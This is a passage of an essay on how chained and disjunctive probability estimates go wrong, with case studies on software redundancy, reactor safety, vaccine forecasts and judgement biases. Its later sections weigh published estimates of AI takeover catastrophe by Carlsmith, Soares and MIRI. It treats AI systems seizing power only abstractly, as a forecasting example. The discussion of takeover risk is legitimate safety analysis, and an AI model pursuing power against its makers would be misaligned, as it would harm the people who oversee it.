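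Missing routes affect the estimate more when the steps describe one particular plan and the outcome is defined broadly. Carlsmith's premises are nearly necessary for the catastrophe he had in mind, in which AI systems themselves take power. They would be much less necessary for any catastrophe involving AI, including deliberate misuse by people, so his 5.1% estimate would be a much weaker guide to the total probability of that broader outcome.

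## Options and safeguards that fail together

An extra option raises the total probability only to the extent that it can work when the others fail. Ten kinds of motor are no better than one if all ten need a lubricant that nobody can make. Engineers use the term common cause for a single fact or event that makes several things fail together. A common cause can make ten options or safeguards little more effective than three.

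### A shared obstacle for each subsystem

Drexler's five subsystems, with ten independent options each, gave a 99.5% chance of a workable machine. Now suppose that each subsystem has a 20% chance of meeting an obstacle that defeats all ten of its options, while each option still has a 50% chance overall. An option's chance must then be 62.5% when there is no obstacle, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Someone who judged the options one at a time would give the same 50% as before. But the chance that at least one of the ten works is now

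0.8 × (1 − 0.375¹⁰) = 0.79996

and the chance that all five subsystems have a working option is 0.79996⁵, or about 33%. More options can't raise this figure noticeably, because the obstacles alone limit it to 0.8⁵.

| Options per subsystem | All options independent | A separate 20% obstacle for each subsystem | One 20% obstacle for the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| 3 | 51% | 25% | 61% |
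| 5 | 85% | 32% | 77% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 33% | 80% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 33% | 80% |

In the last column, a single obstacle would defeat every option in all five subsystems. The machine has an 80% chance of success, because only one obstacle has to be absent instead of five. Dependence between options for the same part lowers the overall chance, but dependence between different parts raises it, as the mayor's attitude did for the six permits. Richard Jones's doubts about sticky surfaces and heat fit the last column best, because those problems would affect every subsystem.

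Even an unlikely obstacle matters when every subsystem has one. If each of the five subsystems has a 5% chance of meeting an obstacle that blocks all its options, the machine's chance of working can't exceed 77%. An option that avoids the obstacle therefore helps more than any number of options that share it. Suppose the engineer finds an eleventh option for each subsystem, and it works in 30% of the cases where the obstacle blocks the other ten. This raises each subsystem's chance of working from 80% to 86%, and the machine's from 33% to 47%.

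### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers rarely learn how often their options would have failed together, because they stop trying options once one works. With software, researchers can run every option and count how often they fail together. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Calculations of the benefit usually assumed that separate programmers make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that assumption.

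Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers were students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California. Each wrote a small anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of an older program that had been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such inputs might correspond to about twenty years of use.

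The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and three or more on 704 of those, including two inputs on which eight failed. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 inputs with two or more failures and less than one with three or more. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and their test statistic of 100.5 was far above the 2.33 required.

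Distance between the programmers didn't prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected by chance. Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees.

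Voting still helped. According to figures that Knight and Leveson published later, a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single version, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one application and might not extend to others, and they didn't conclude that N-version programming never works.

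### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input, let θ be the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would get it wrong. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs, therefore,

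P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The independent formula gives only the first term on the right. It is correct only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The difference is small because the two conditions are similar.

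The error from assuming independence is much larger when nearly all inputs are easy and a few are hard. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest inputs defeat only one programmer in ten. A single program fails on about one input in 5,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in this case it takes seventeen.

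Adding versions can also make a vote less reliable. Suppose one input in 1,000 is so misleading that 60% of programmers get it wrong, while everyone gets the others right. A single program fails on 0.06% of inputs, a vote of three on about 0.065%, and a vote of a very large number on almost 0.1%. The vote needs a majority of correct answers because the computer has no way to identify the right one, whereas an engineer who can recognise a working motor needs only one that works.

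### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the 1986 result. They called the process used by the experiment's student programmers casual, thought 200 acceptance tests were too few, and pointed out that the programs were short. They also said their own experiment, with six versions in six programming languages, had found very few identical faults.

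In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. They said the 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, and came after the students' own testing. They also argued that a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, even if their faults are not identical. In their experiment, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code had often caused failures on the same input. The UCLA group had not reported a statistical test for such shared failures. Knight and Leveson added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and fixed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ.

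Counting identical faults does not rebut the evidence about coincident failures. Avizienis could still have been right that stricter methods would make failures less dependent, but his group needed failure data to show it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes how a NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, collected such data for 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the team also rejected independence. The average program had a failure rate of 0.6%, and votes of three had a rate of 0.02%. Independence would have predicted at most about 0.01%, so the dependence was much weaker than in the 1986 experiment. A discount for shared failures that fits one set of programs may therefore be badly wrong for another.

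More testing may not remove the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. They suggest that test designers may overlook the same cases as programmers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike.

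Cost used to limit how many versions of a program people wrote, but language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun to experiment with many versions again (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). If one model writes all the versions, they may well contain the same mistakes.

### Safeguards with a common weakness

A low estimate of the risk of an accident often comes from a chain argument in which the steps are failures. The accident happens only if every safeguard fails, so an engineer multiplies their failure probabilities. Suppose a plant has two shutdown systems and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from causes that disable both, such as the loss of a shared power supply. The chance that both fail is then

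0.0001 + 0.0009² = 0.0001008

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the independent estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third system with the same weakness would lower the independent estimate to one in a billion but leave the real figure at about one in 10,000. Reducing the shared part from a tenth of failures to a twentieth would halve the risk. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

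Designers sometimes treat disagreement between two safeguards as a warning. In the 1980s, Swedish railways ran two separately written signalling programs in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the results differed. On the Airbus A310, the computers controlling the flaps disconnected themselves if their outputs differed too much. Comparing outputs protects against a mistake in one program, but not the same mistake in both.

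Tests can't establish extremely low failure rates in any reasonable time. American regulators wanted critical systems in airliners to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at that level of reliability, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak.

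### Calculated and observed reactor accidents

The Reactor Safety Study applied this kind of calculation to nuclear power in 1975. The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen directed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His team listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe. They then worked out which combinations of safety failures would let the core melt and estimated their probabilities. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

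Rasmussen's team knew about common causes. When they couldn't calculate how strongly some failures depended on each other, they took the geometric mean of the joint probability under complete independence and under complete dependence. For two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands, those probabilities are one in a million and one in 1,000, and the geometric mean is about one in 32,000. This is safer than assuming independence, but it is three times too low in the example above, because the midpoint isn't derived from any property of the systems.

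In March 1975, a few months before the final report, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks around electrical cables when he accidentally set fire to the foam sealing the gaps. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. It disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, and the operators had to use other pumps to keep the core covered with water. The cooling systems had separate pumps and pipes, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire to reach them all.

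In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method of Rasmussen's study but criticised its use of the geometric mean for common causes. The group concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

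Commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, so at Rasmussen's rate, about one core melt would be expected. Five reactors have had major ones: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is five times the calculated rate. But the three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause, a tsunami that flooded nearly all of the plant's emergency generators, so it is better to test the rate by counting three accidents than five. If the calculated rate were right and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. Rasmussen's team studied only two American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. Counting partial meltdowns at early plants would raise the observed rate, though. The record suggests that one in 20,000 was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the designs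 the team analysed.

### Trial phases and shared platforms in a vaccine forecast

A vaccine must pass a chain of trials, but the world needed only one of many candidates to succeed against COVID-19. McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) modelled both the trials and the alternatives in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, written for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. They collected data on 235 candidates and asked 16 experts for probabilities. The table gives the experts' average estimates for a well-funded candidate beside the historical success rates for simple vaccines.

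| Stage | Simple vaccines in the past | Well-funded COVID-19 vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical research, before trials in people | 40% | 66% |
| Phase 1 trial | 70% | 78% |
| Phase 2 trial | 45% | 67% |
| Phase 3 trial, the largest | 70% | 46% |
| Product of these four | 9% | 16% |

The experts gave phase 3 a lower chance of success than usual because they had raised the chances of the earlier phases. In an emergency, developers would take weak candidates further, leaving more flaws to be found in phase 3. The experts gave a 74% chance of regulatory approval after a successful phase 3, which makes the chance of passing every step about 12%. Their figures imply a 23% chance from phase 2 onwards. The NHS's *Probability of Success and Timelines for the Development of Vaccines* reports a historical success rate of 10% within ten years for vaccines against emerging viral diseases.

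The 235 candidates had very different chances of approval, so they should not be counted as equal options. In the model, the 178 candidates from small biotechnology companies and universities without much outside funding had, on average, a 0.3% chance each of approval by September 2023. The 23 candidates with substantial outside funding or a large drug company behind them made up about a tenth of the list but accounted for nearly three quarters of the expected approvals.

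McDonnell and colleagues also allowed for common causes within a platform, the basic technology that a group of vaccines shares. Their model simulated the future 30,000 times. Within each simulation, a scientific success or failure changed the chances of the other vaccines on the same platform:

new chance = P + C × (A − P)

Here P is the chance of success originally assumed for that phase, A is the platform's success rate so far at that phase, and C measures how informative one result is about the others. For vaccines that use a harmless virus as a carrier, the experts thought results would be highly informative, so C was 0.5. If the first such vaccine to finish phase 3 failed, the next one's chance of success fell from 50% to 25%. For RNA vaccines, C was only 0.125, and a first failure lowered the chance from 47% to 41%.

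The model could therefore show which vaccines were worth adding to a portfolio. McDonnell and colleagues started with the most promising candidate, Sinovac's, which succeeded in 35% of simulations. They then added the vaccine that succeeded most often in the simulations where Sinovac's failed, and kept adding vaccines in this way until they had six. Oxford and AstraZeneca's vaccine came fourth, ahead of Novavax's, although its own chance was slightly lower (26.3% compared with 26.4%), because Novavax's shared a platform with a vaccine already on the list. At least one of the six succeeded in 85.7% of simulations. If they had been independent, the figure would have been 86.1%, so choosing different platforms avoided nearly all the loss from dependence in the model.

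### The predicted dates and what happened

McDonnell and colleagues estimated a less than 2% chance that a vaccine would be approved in 2020, a 50% chance by the end of April 2021 and an 85% chance by the end of 2021. They counted approval, including conditional approval, from a regulator with strict standards, but not emergency authorisation. They also shifted all the experts' estimates together, making them all more pessimistic or all more optimistic.

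| Estimates used | When approval becomes more likely than not | Chance of at least one approval in three years | Average number approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | April 2022 | just over 80% | 1.7 |
| Standard | end of April 2021 | more than 99% | 5.5 |
| Optimistic | January 2021 | almost 100% | 18 |

On 21 December 2020, the European Commission gave the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine a conditional approval. This approval counted, unlike the British and American emergency-use authorisations earlier that month, so the event happened in a period to which the model had given a probability of less than 2%. Three more vaccines won conditional European approval by mid-March 2021. An earlier portfolio model, from April 2020, had done worse on the number of vaccines. *Simulation Model for Productivity, Risk and GDP Impact Forecasting*, in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that this model gave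 about a 40% chance of no approval within 18 months and about a 93% chance of no more than two.

The model's treatment of time probably made an early approval look too unlikely, although one surprise at 2% proves little, as with Trump's nomination. The experts' most likely time for phase 3 was nine months, and a fifth of their answers were around three months or less. McDonnell and colleagues used three months as the minimum, apart from adjustments for funding and platform, and did the same for approval, with a minimum of one month. This ruled out the quickest outcomes some experts thought possible. BioNTech and Pfizer started their main phase 3 trial in late July and had clear results in November. European approval followed about three weeks after the formal application, though regulators had been examining data since October.

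The production forecast was less accurate than the approval forecast. McDonnell and colleagues expected manufacturers to need until at least December 2021 to make 115 million doses, enough for the world's health workers. By the end of that month, people had received about nine billion doses. Many of these came from Chinese manufacturers or were given under emergency authorisations, which the approval forecast excluded, but this can't explain most of the gap.

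The number of successes suggests that the model left out a common cause. The American government's Operation Warp Speed had backed six vaccines, two on each of three platforms. The model predicted an average of 1.4 successes by September 2023 and gave a 17% chance of three or more. By the end of 2021, five had European approval. This may be partly because the experts underestimated every candidate, but many of the vaccines also targeted the virus's spike protein, which turned out to be a good choice. If it had been a bad one, vaccines on several platforms could have failed together, but in the model a failed trial on one platform never lowered the chances of vaccines on another. McDonnell and colleagues acknowledged that a large mutation could have defeated every vaccine in the portfolio, but they left this out of the calculation. Even a 5% chance of such an event would have made the whole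 portfolio about ten times as likely to fail as the model's estimate of 0.5%.

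## How the total probability comes out too low or too high

A forecaster who adds up the routes to an outcome can get a total that is too low by giving too little weight to routes missing from her list, or too high by slightly overrating each of many listed routes. Psychologists have produced both errors in experiments, often just by dividing the same question differently.

### Causes missing from the list

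A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of technologies too new to have an accident record. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when possible causes are missing from such a diagram.

The full tree for a car that won't start had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and mischief, and a seventh called "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed this way and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. Some students saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. Their instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

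These students should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives their results and those of professional mechanics who did the same task. The last column is the sum of what people with the full tree assigned to the removed branches and to "other".

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shortened tree | What "other" should have been |
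|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first group, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but "other" rose by only six. Most of the rest went to the battery, which rose from 26% to 43%, and the fuel system. The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, yet Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with only 16% for students with the same tree. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree, so the comparison is rough.

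The students' answers had to add up to 100, so any probability missing from "other" went to another branch. In a forecast, the missing probability can be left out of the total. A second study found signs of this when people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. Suppose an outcome has a 30% chance, and 46.8% of that chance comes from unlisted routes. A forecaster who judges the listed routes correctly but gives the unlisted ones only 14.0/46.8 of their correct probability, as the first group did, will arrive at about 20%.

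Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. First, people may fail to think of the missing causes. Second, they may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a broken ignition switch under "battery" because both are electrical. That would make part of the effect a misunderstanding instead of an error about probability. Third, they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. This is reasonable for many diagrams, although the students' instructions had warned against it.

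Professional designers also miss routes. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. A record of failures from all causes can show that a diagram has a gap like this, whereas closer study of its existing branches won't. In 1980, about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled. If an engineer adds up the causes she can think of and gets one in 10,000, she has probably left something out unless she can explain why her dam is more than thirty times safer than usual.

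### Judging whether at least one thing happens

A total can also come out too low even when every route is listed. Busemeyer and colleagues report average judgments that Fisk published in 2002, when he asked people how likely each of two events was and how likely it was that at least one of them was true. The last column gives the chance of at least one being true that the two single judgments would imply if the events were independent.

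| The two events | One event | The other event | At least one, judged directly | At least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely | 36% | 14% | 27% | 45% |
| One likely, one unlikely | 73% | 23% | 59% | 79% |
| Both likely | 80% | 62% | 75% | 92% |

All three direct judgments are impossible, because the chance that at least one event happens can't be lower than the chance of the likelier one. People seem to have settled between the two single figures. The same thing happened in one study of Linda, the outspoken bank teller of the conjunction experiments, where 64 people gave her an average 83% chance of being a feminist but only a 60% chance of being a feminist or a bank teller. Some may have taken "or" to exclude being both, which would lower the correct answer. Still, anyone who asks a panel whether "route A or route B" will succeed should also ask about each route separately.

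### Support theory

Naming particular cases usually raises people's probability estimates. Busemeyer and colleagues mention that people thought an Alpine photograph was more likely to come from Switzerland than from Europe. People also gave death by homicide a higher probability when the question mentioned homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger, though those two cases cover every homicide.

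Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler tried to explain such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) and s(B) are the supports for two descriptions, then

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

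Unpacking means replacing a general description with a list of its particular cases. In the theory, this tends to increase support, because the list reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes the cases easier to imagine.

Suppose a company will choose its next director from its own staff or from outside. A shareholder's support for each is 2, so she gives each a 50% chance. An analyst then rewrites "from outside" as "from a competitor, from another industry or from government", and the shareholder's support for each of these is 1. Their total support of 3 raises her probability for an outsider to 3/5, or 60%, and lowers her probability for an insider to 40%. The analyst could reverse the change by unpacking "from its own staff" too.

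Asking about each kind of outsider separately raises the total further. The alternative in each question is now "anyone else", a vague description that covers the insiders and the other two kinds of outsider. If "anyone else" has a support of 3, each kind of outsider gets 25%, and the three add up to 75%. She still gives an insider 50%, so her probabilities add up to 125%.

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. Unpacking an event raised its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowered it. Judged probabilities added up to 100% for two alternatives but to more than 100% for three or more. The excess was larger when people gave probabilities than when they estimated frequencies. The analyst might therefore get a more consistent answer by asking how many of 100 similar companies would choose each kind of director.

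Later results don't fit the theory as well. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that judgments about only two alternatives can add up to more or less than 100%. Unpacking can also lower a probability. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, this happens when the list names one unlikely case and groups the others together. If the analyst had written "a retired general or any other outsider", the shareholder might have pictured the general and thought an outsider less likely.

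Support theory describes what probabilities people give, but doesn't determine which are best. If the shareholder had forgotten that companies hire from government, the analyst's list gave her useful information, and 60% may be a better answer than 50%. The students with the shortened fault tree would also have given better answers if somebody had named the missing branches. But a forecaster who lists the routes to only one of two outcomes can't tell how much of the rise comes from information and how much from the wording. The 125% total is clearly too high, whatever the shareholder knows.

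The same difficulty affects experts who study how history might have gone differently. Tetlock and Lebow studied professional observers of world politics in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled answers tended to deny that events they had already explained could easily have turned out otherwise. Experiments that encouraged experts to unpack the alternatives, by imagining particular ones, made many of them more open to such possibilities. However, the more effort they put into this, the greater the risk that they gave too much probability to too many alternatives.

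### How categories pull estimates towards equal shares

The number of categories in a question can affect the answer even if nobody has forgotten anything. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed this in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), which reports five studies. They suggest that people start by giving every category on offer the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. A simple version of this idea is

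stated probability = (1 − w) × own belief + w × equal share

where w is the strength of the pull, and the equal share is the fraction of the categories that belong to the event. Take the town that wants its railway station to reopen, and a resident who really thinks the chance is 20%. With w at 0.25, her answer depends on how the council divides up the question.

| Categories in the question | Equal share for reopening | Stated chance of reopening |
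|---|---|---|
| It reopens, or it doesn't | 1/2 | 27.5% |
| Four ways of reopening, or it doesn't | 4/5 | 35% |
| It reopens, or four reasons why it stays closed | 1/5 | 20% |

A council could make the answer optimistic by listing many ways of reopening, or pessimistic by listing many obstacles. The last answer is correct only because the equal share happens to match the resident's belief.

A small change in wording can change the categories people have in mind. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people give a higher probability to "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" than to "the hottest day next week will be Sunday". The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

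Fox and Clemen found that the pull was weaker for people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. They also argued that forgotten causes, unclear categories and people guessing what the experimenter wanted can't fully explain it. The pull fits another result of the 1978 experiment. The abstract of *Fault trees* reports that when the experimenters split one branch into two, people thought its causes more important.

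The pull towards equal shares probably can't explain the students' answers on the shortened trees by itself. Those trees had four branches, so the equal share for "other" was 25%. A belief of 46.8% pulled towards 25% would still be above 25%, but the students said 14%. They probably also failed to think of the missing causes, or trusted the diagram too much.

### The multiple-stage fallacy in reverse

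People who make a chain argument can get too low a total probability by underestimating the probability of each of many steps. One critic has pointed out that an author can also make almost anything look nearly certain by slightly overestimating the probability of each of many alternative routes. The table gives the chance that at least one of several independent routes succeeds.

| Chance of each route | 10 routes | 20 routes | 30 routes |
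|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 96% |

Few people could tell by intuition whether an unfamiliar route has a 2% or a 10% chance. With thirty routes, the outcome is slightly less likely than not at 2% each and almost certain at 10% each. Random noise of the kind that Costello and Watts studied pushes small probabilities upwards, so a careful and honest forecaster could overestimate each route's chance without noticing. The at-least-one formula also makes the error harder to spot. Adding thirty routes at 10% would give 300%, which is obviously wrong, but the formula gives a believable 96%.

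A common cause makes the overestimate larger. If the cause has a 50% chance of blocking all twenty routes, and each route has a 20% chance otherwise, then each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the total is 49% instead of the 88% in the table.

Few authors calculate such a total openly. More often they call the case for an outcome disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things would be enough, and leave readers to conclude that the outcome must be very likely. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is an example. It argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people because it might have many advantages over them, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of these would be enough.

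Hardly anyone doubts that computers can be faster than people, but it is less certain that speed would be enough. The same doubt may apply to other advantages. If scientific progress depends mainly on slow experiments, thinking faster or being better at mathematics may not help much, and these advantages are closer to one route than to many. MIRI's argument is much stronger if the main limit is the quality of scientists' ideas. Settling this would take evidence about what limits scientific progress, beyond a list of advantages.

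Some outcomes can come about by many routes, just as others require many steps, so a long list of routes doesn't by itself make a disjunctive argument fallacious. A critic has to show that the author overestimated the probability of the routes, counted the same route twice or ignored something that would block several of them.

### Chains in both directions

A forecaster can check for both errors by arguing for the opposite outcome in the same way. Suppose she thinks a catastrophe needs six steps and gives each a 60% chance, conditional on the earlier ones. The product is 4.7%. She then lists six things that have to go right for people to stay safe, and these also seem to deserve 60% each, so she gets 4.7% for safety. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, because the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, but hers add up to only 9.3%.

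The two lists can't both be right. On the first list, a failure at any step prevents the catastrophe. The first step fails 40% of the time, so people are safe in at least 40% of cases. On the second list, they are safe in less than 5% of cases. At least one list must contain optional steps or probabilities that are too low.

Scaling both figures up until they sum to 100%, which gives 50% each, is right only if both products were too low by the same factor. If the steps to catastrophe are all necessary and she has conditioned them properly, 4.7% is correct for the catastrophe and the error lies entirely in the chain to safety. She can find out which chain is wrong by imagining particular cases. For example, she can ask whether a catastrophe always follows when the second requirement for safety fails, or whether one of the six steps to catastrophe might still fail.

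The two products don't contradict each other if she calls both of them lower bounds. She has then described one route to each outcome, and the remaining 90.7% covers cases she hasn't considered. Because a lower bound is a weaker claim than a forecast, she should not present either 4.7% as her forecast.

The check can also uncover inflated totals. If she lists routes to catastrophe and gets 80%, then lists routes to safety and gets 70%, the excess of 50 points shows that she has overrated something. Support theory predicts this when someone considers one list at a time. A total of 100% doesn't prove that her estimates are accurate, because two errors can cancel, and she may adjust the second list to reach 100%.

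### Soares's list of what has to go right

Carlsmith built a chain of steps leading to catastrophe and got about 5% by 2070. The next year, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, built a chain leading to survival. His post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) put the chance of ruin from AGI at more than 90% within the lifetimes of people now alive. Soares argued that survival is the narrow target, because many things have to go right and most failures lead to ruin. He was answering readers who thought he considered ruin the narrow target.

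Soares grouped the requirements under three headings. First, the state of the world has to allow a good outcome. For example, a leading organisation needs enough time to make its system safe, and governments must not get in the way. Second, researchers have to solve alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and they have to see every lethal difficulty far enough in advance. Third, the organisation that builds AGI has to tell real solutions from false ones, notice warning signs and avoid leaking the technology. Soares gave no probabilities for the individual items and called the list a toy model.

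He anticipated the objection that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the requirements are correlated and that survival is therefore more likely than the product of their individual probabilities. They all depend on how competently people and institutions deal with AGI. He also accepted that some requirements can replace each other, since a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team.

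A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on competence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity proves highly competent, in which case each of the three groups of requirements has a 90% chance. Otherwise each has a 20% chance. The probability of survival is then

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.08

or 8%. Each group on its own has a 27% chance, and multiplying three of these would give only 2%. With a 30% chance of high competence, survival rises to 22%. Adding further requirements would barely change the result for a competent world if each was nearly certain there, so the length of the list matters much less than the chance of competence.

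Soares himself identified this as the assumption that could undermine his argument. He doubted that people would become much more competent about AGI than they are about other things, and cited the American government's early response to COVID-19, including its restrictions on private testing. He took this as a sign that a warning from an AI accident wouldn't produce a sensible response either. One pandemic is limited evidence, and during the same emergency researchers developed vaccines faster than experts had predicted. A reader also complained that he had left out possible ways to avoid disaster, such as a major effort after a warning, or AI progress slow enough to leave more time.

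Critics of a similar argument compared it to a case against AI image generators. A sceptic could once have listed everything such a program must learn, such as hands, birds and pleasing colour combinations, multiplied the chances, and concluded that it would never work. Image generators do work, partly because the same general ability to learn from examples covers all these things. If each of 24 requirements has a 95% chance of being met, the product is 29%. For the product to reach 90%, each estimate would have to be about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident unless the requirements have something in common.

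The comparison has a weakness that supports Soares. Early image generators made terrible pictures, and developers could improve them over many attempts because a bad picture does little harm. Soares's argument concerns systems that might not allow a second attempt. If a developer prevented each earlier problem before it occurred, that is a reason to expect it to prevent the next. A record of fixing problems only after something went wrong is little evidence that the developer can prevent them.

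Soares's toy model assumes that there is a real alignment problem to solve under time pressure, which roughly corresponds to Carlsmith's first three premises. Carlsmith gave those premises a combined probability of 21% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40) and put the chance of catastrophe at 25% if they all hold. Replacing this 25% with 90% would raise his total from 5% to only 19%. To reach an overall figure above 90%, Soares must also think humanity is more than 90% likely to face the problem. They used different deadlines and definitions, and Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10% by the time Soares wrote, but these differences explain only part of the gap. Anyone deciding between them should therefore consider both how hard alignment is and how competently people will respond.

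### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even after checking the steps, the routes and the opposite chain, a forecaster may have made a mistake she hasn't noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an outcome if the argument behind it is sound. To find the probability of the outcome itself, she has to divide the possibilities into two cases, as for several routes:

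P(outcome) = P(outcome given a sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(outcome given a flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

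The most extreme case concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at an Oxford conference spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, although physicists had not published any such figure. Nobody can be that sure of a scientific argument. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million, the result would be 10⁻¹⁵, which is still tiny but 10²⁵ times the original figure.

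Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain gives transformative AGI by 2043 a probability of 0.4%. If there is a 10% chance that the structure of their argument is faulty, and a 20% chance of the outcome in that case, the total is

0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0236

or about 2.4%, six times the original estimate. About 85% of it comes from the possibility of a fault, so it depends heavily on two numbers that the chain doesn't supply.

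| Chance of a faulty structure | Outcome has a 2% chance in that case | 20% chance | 45% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
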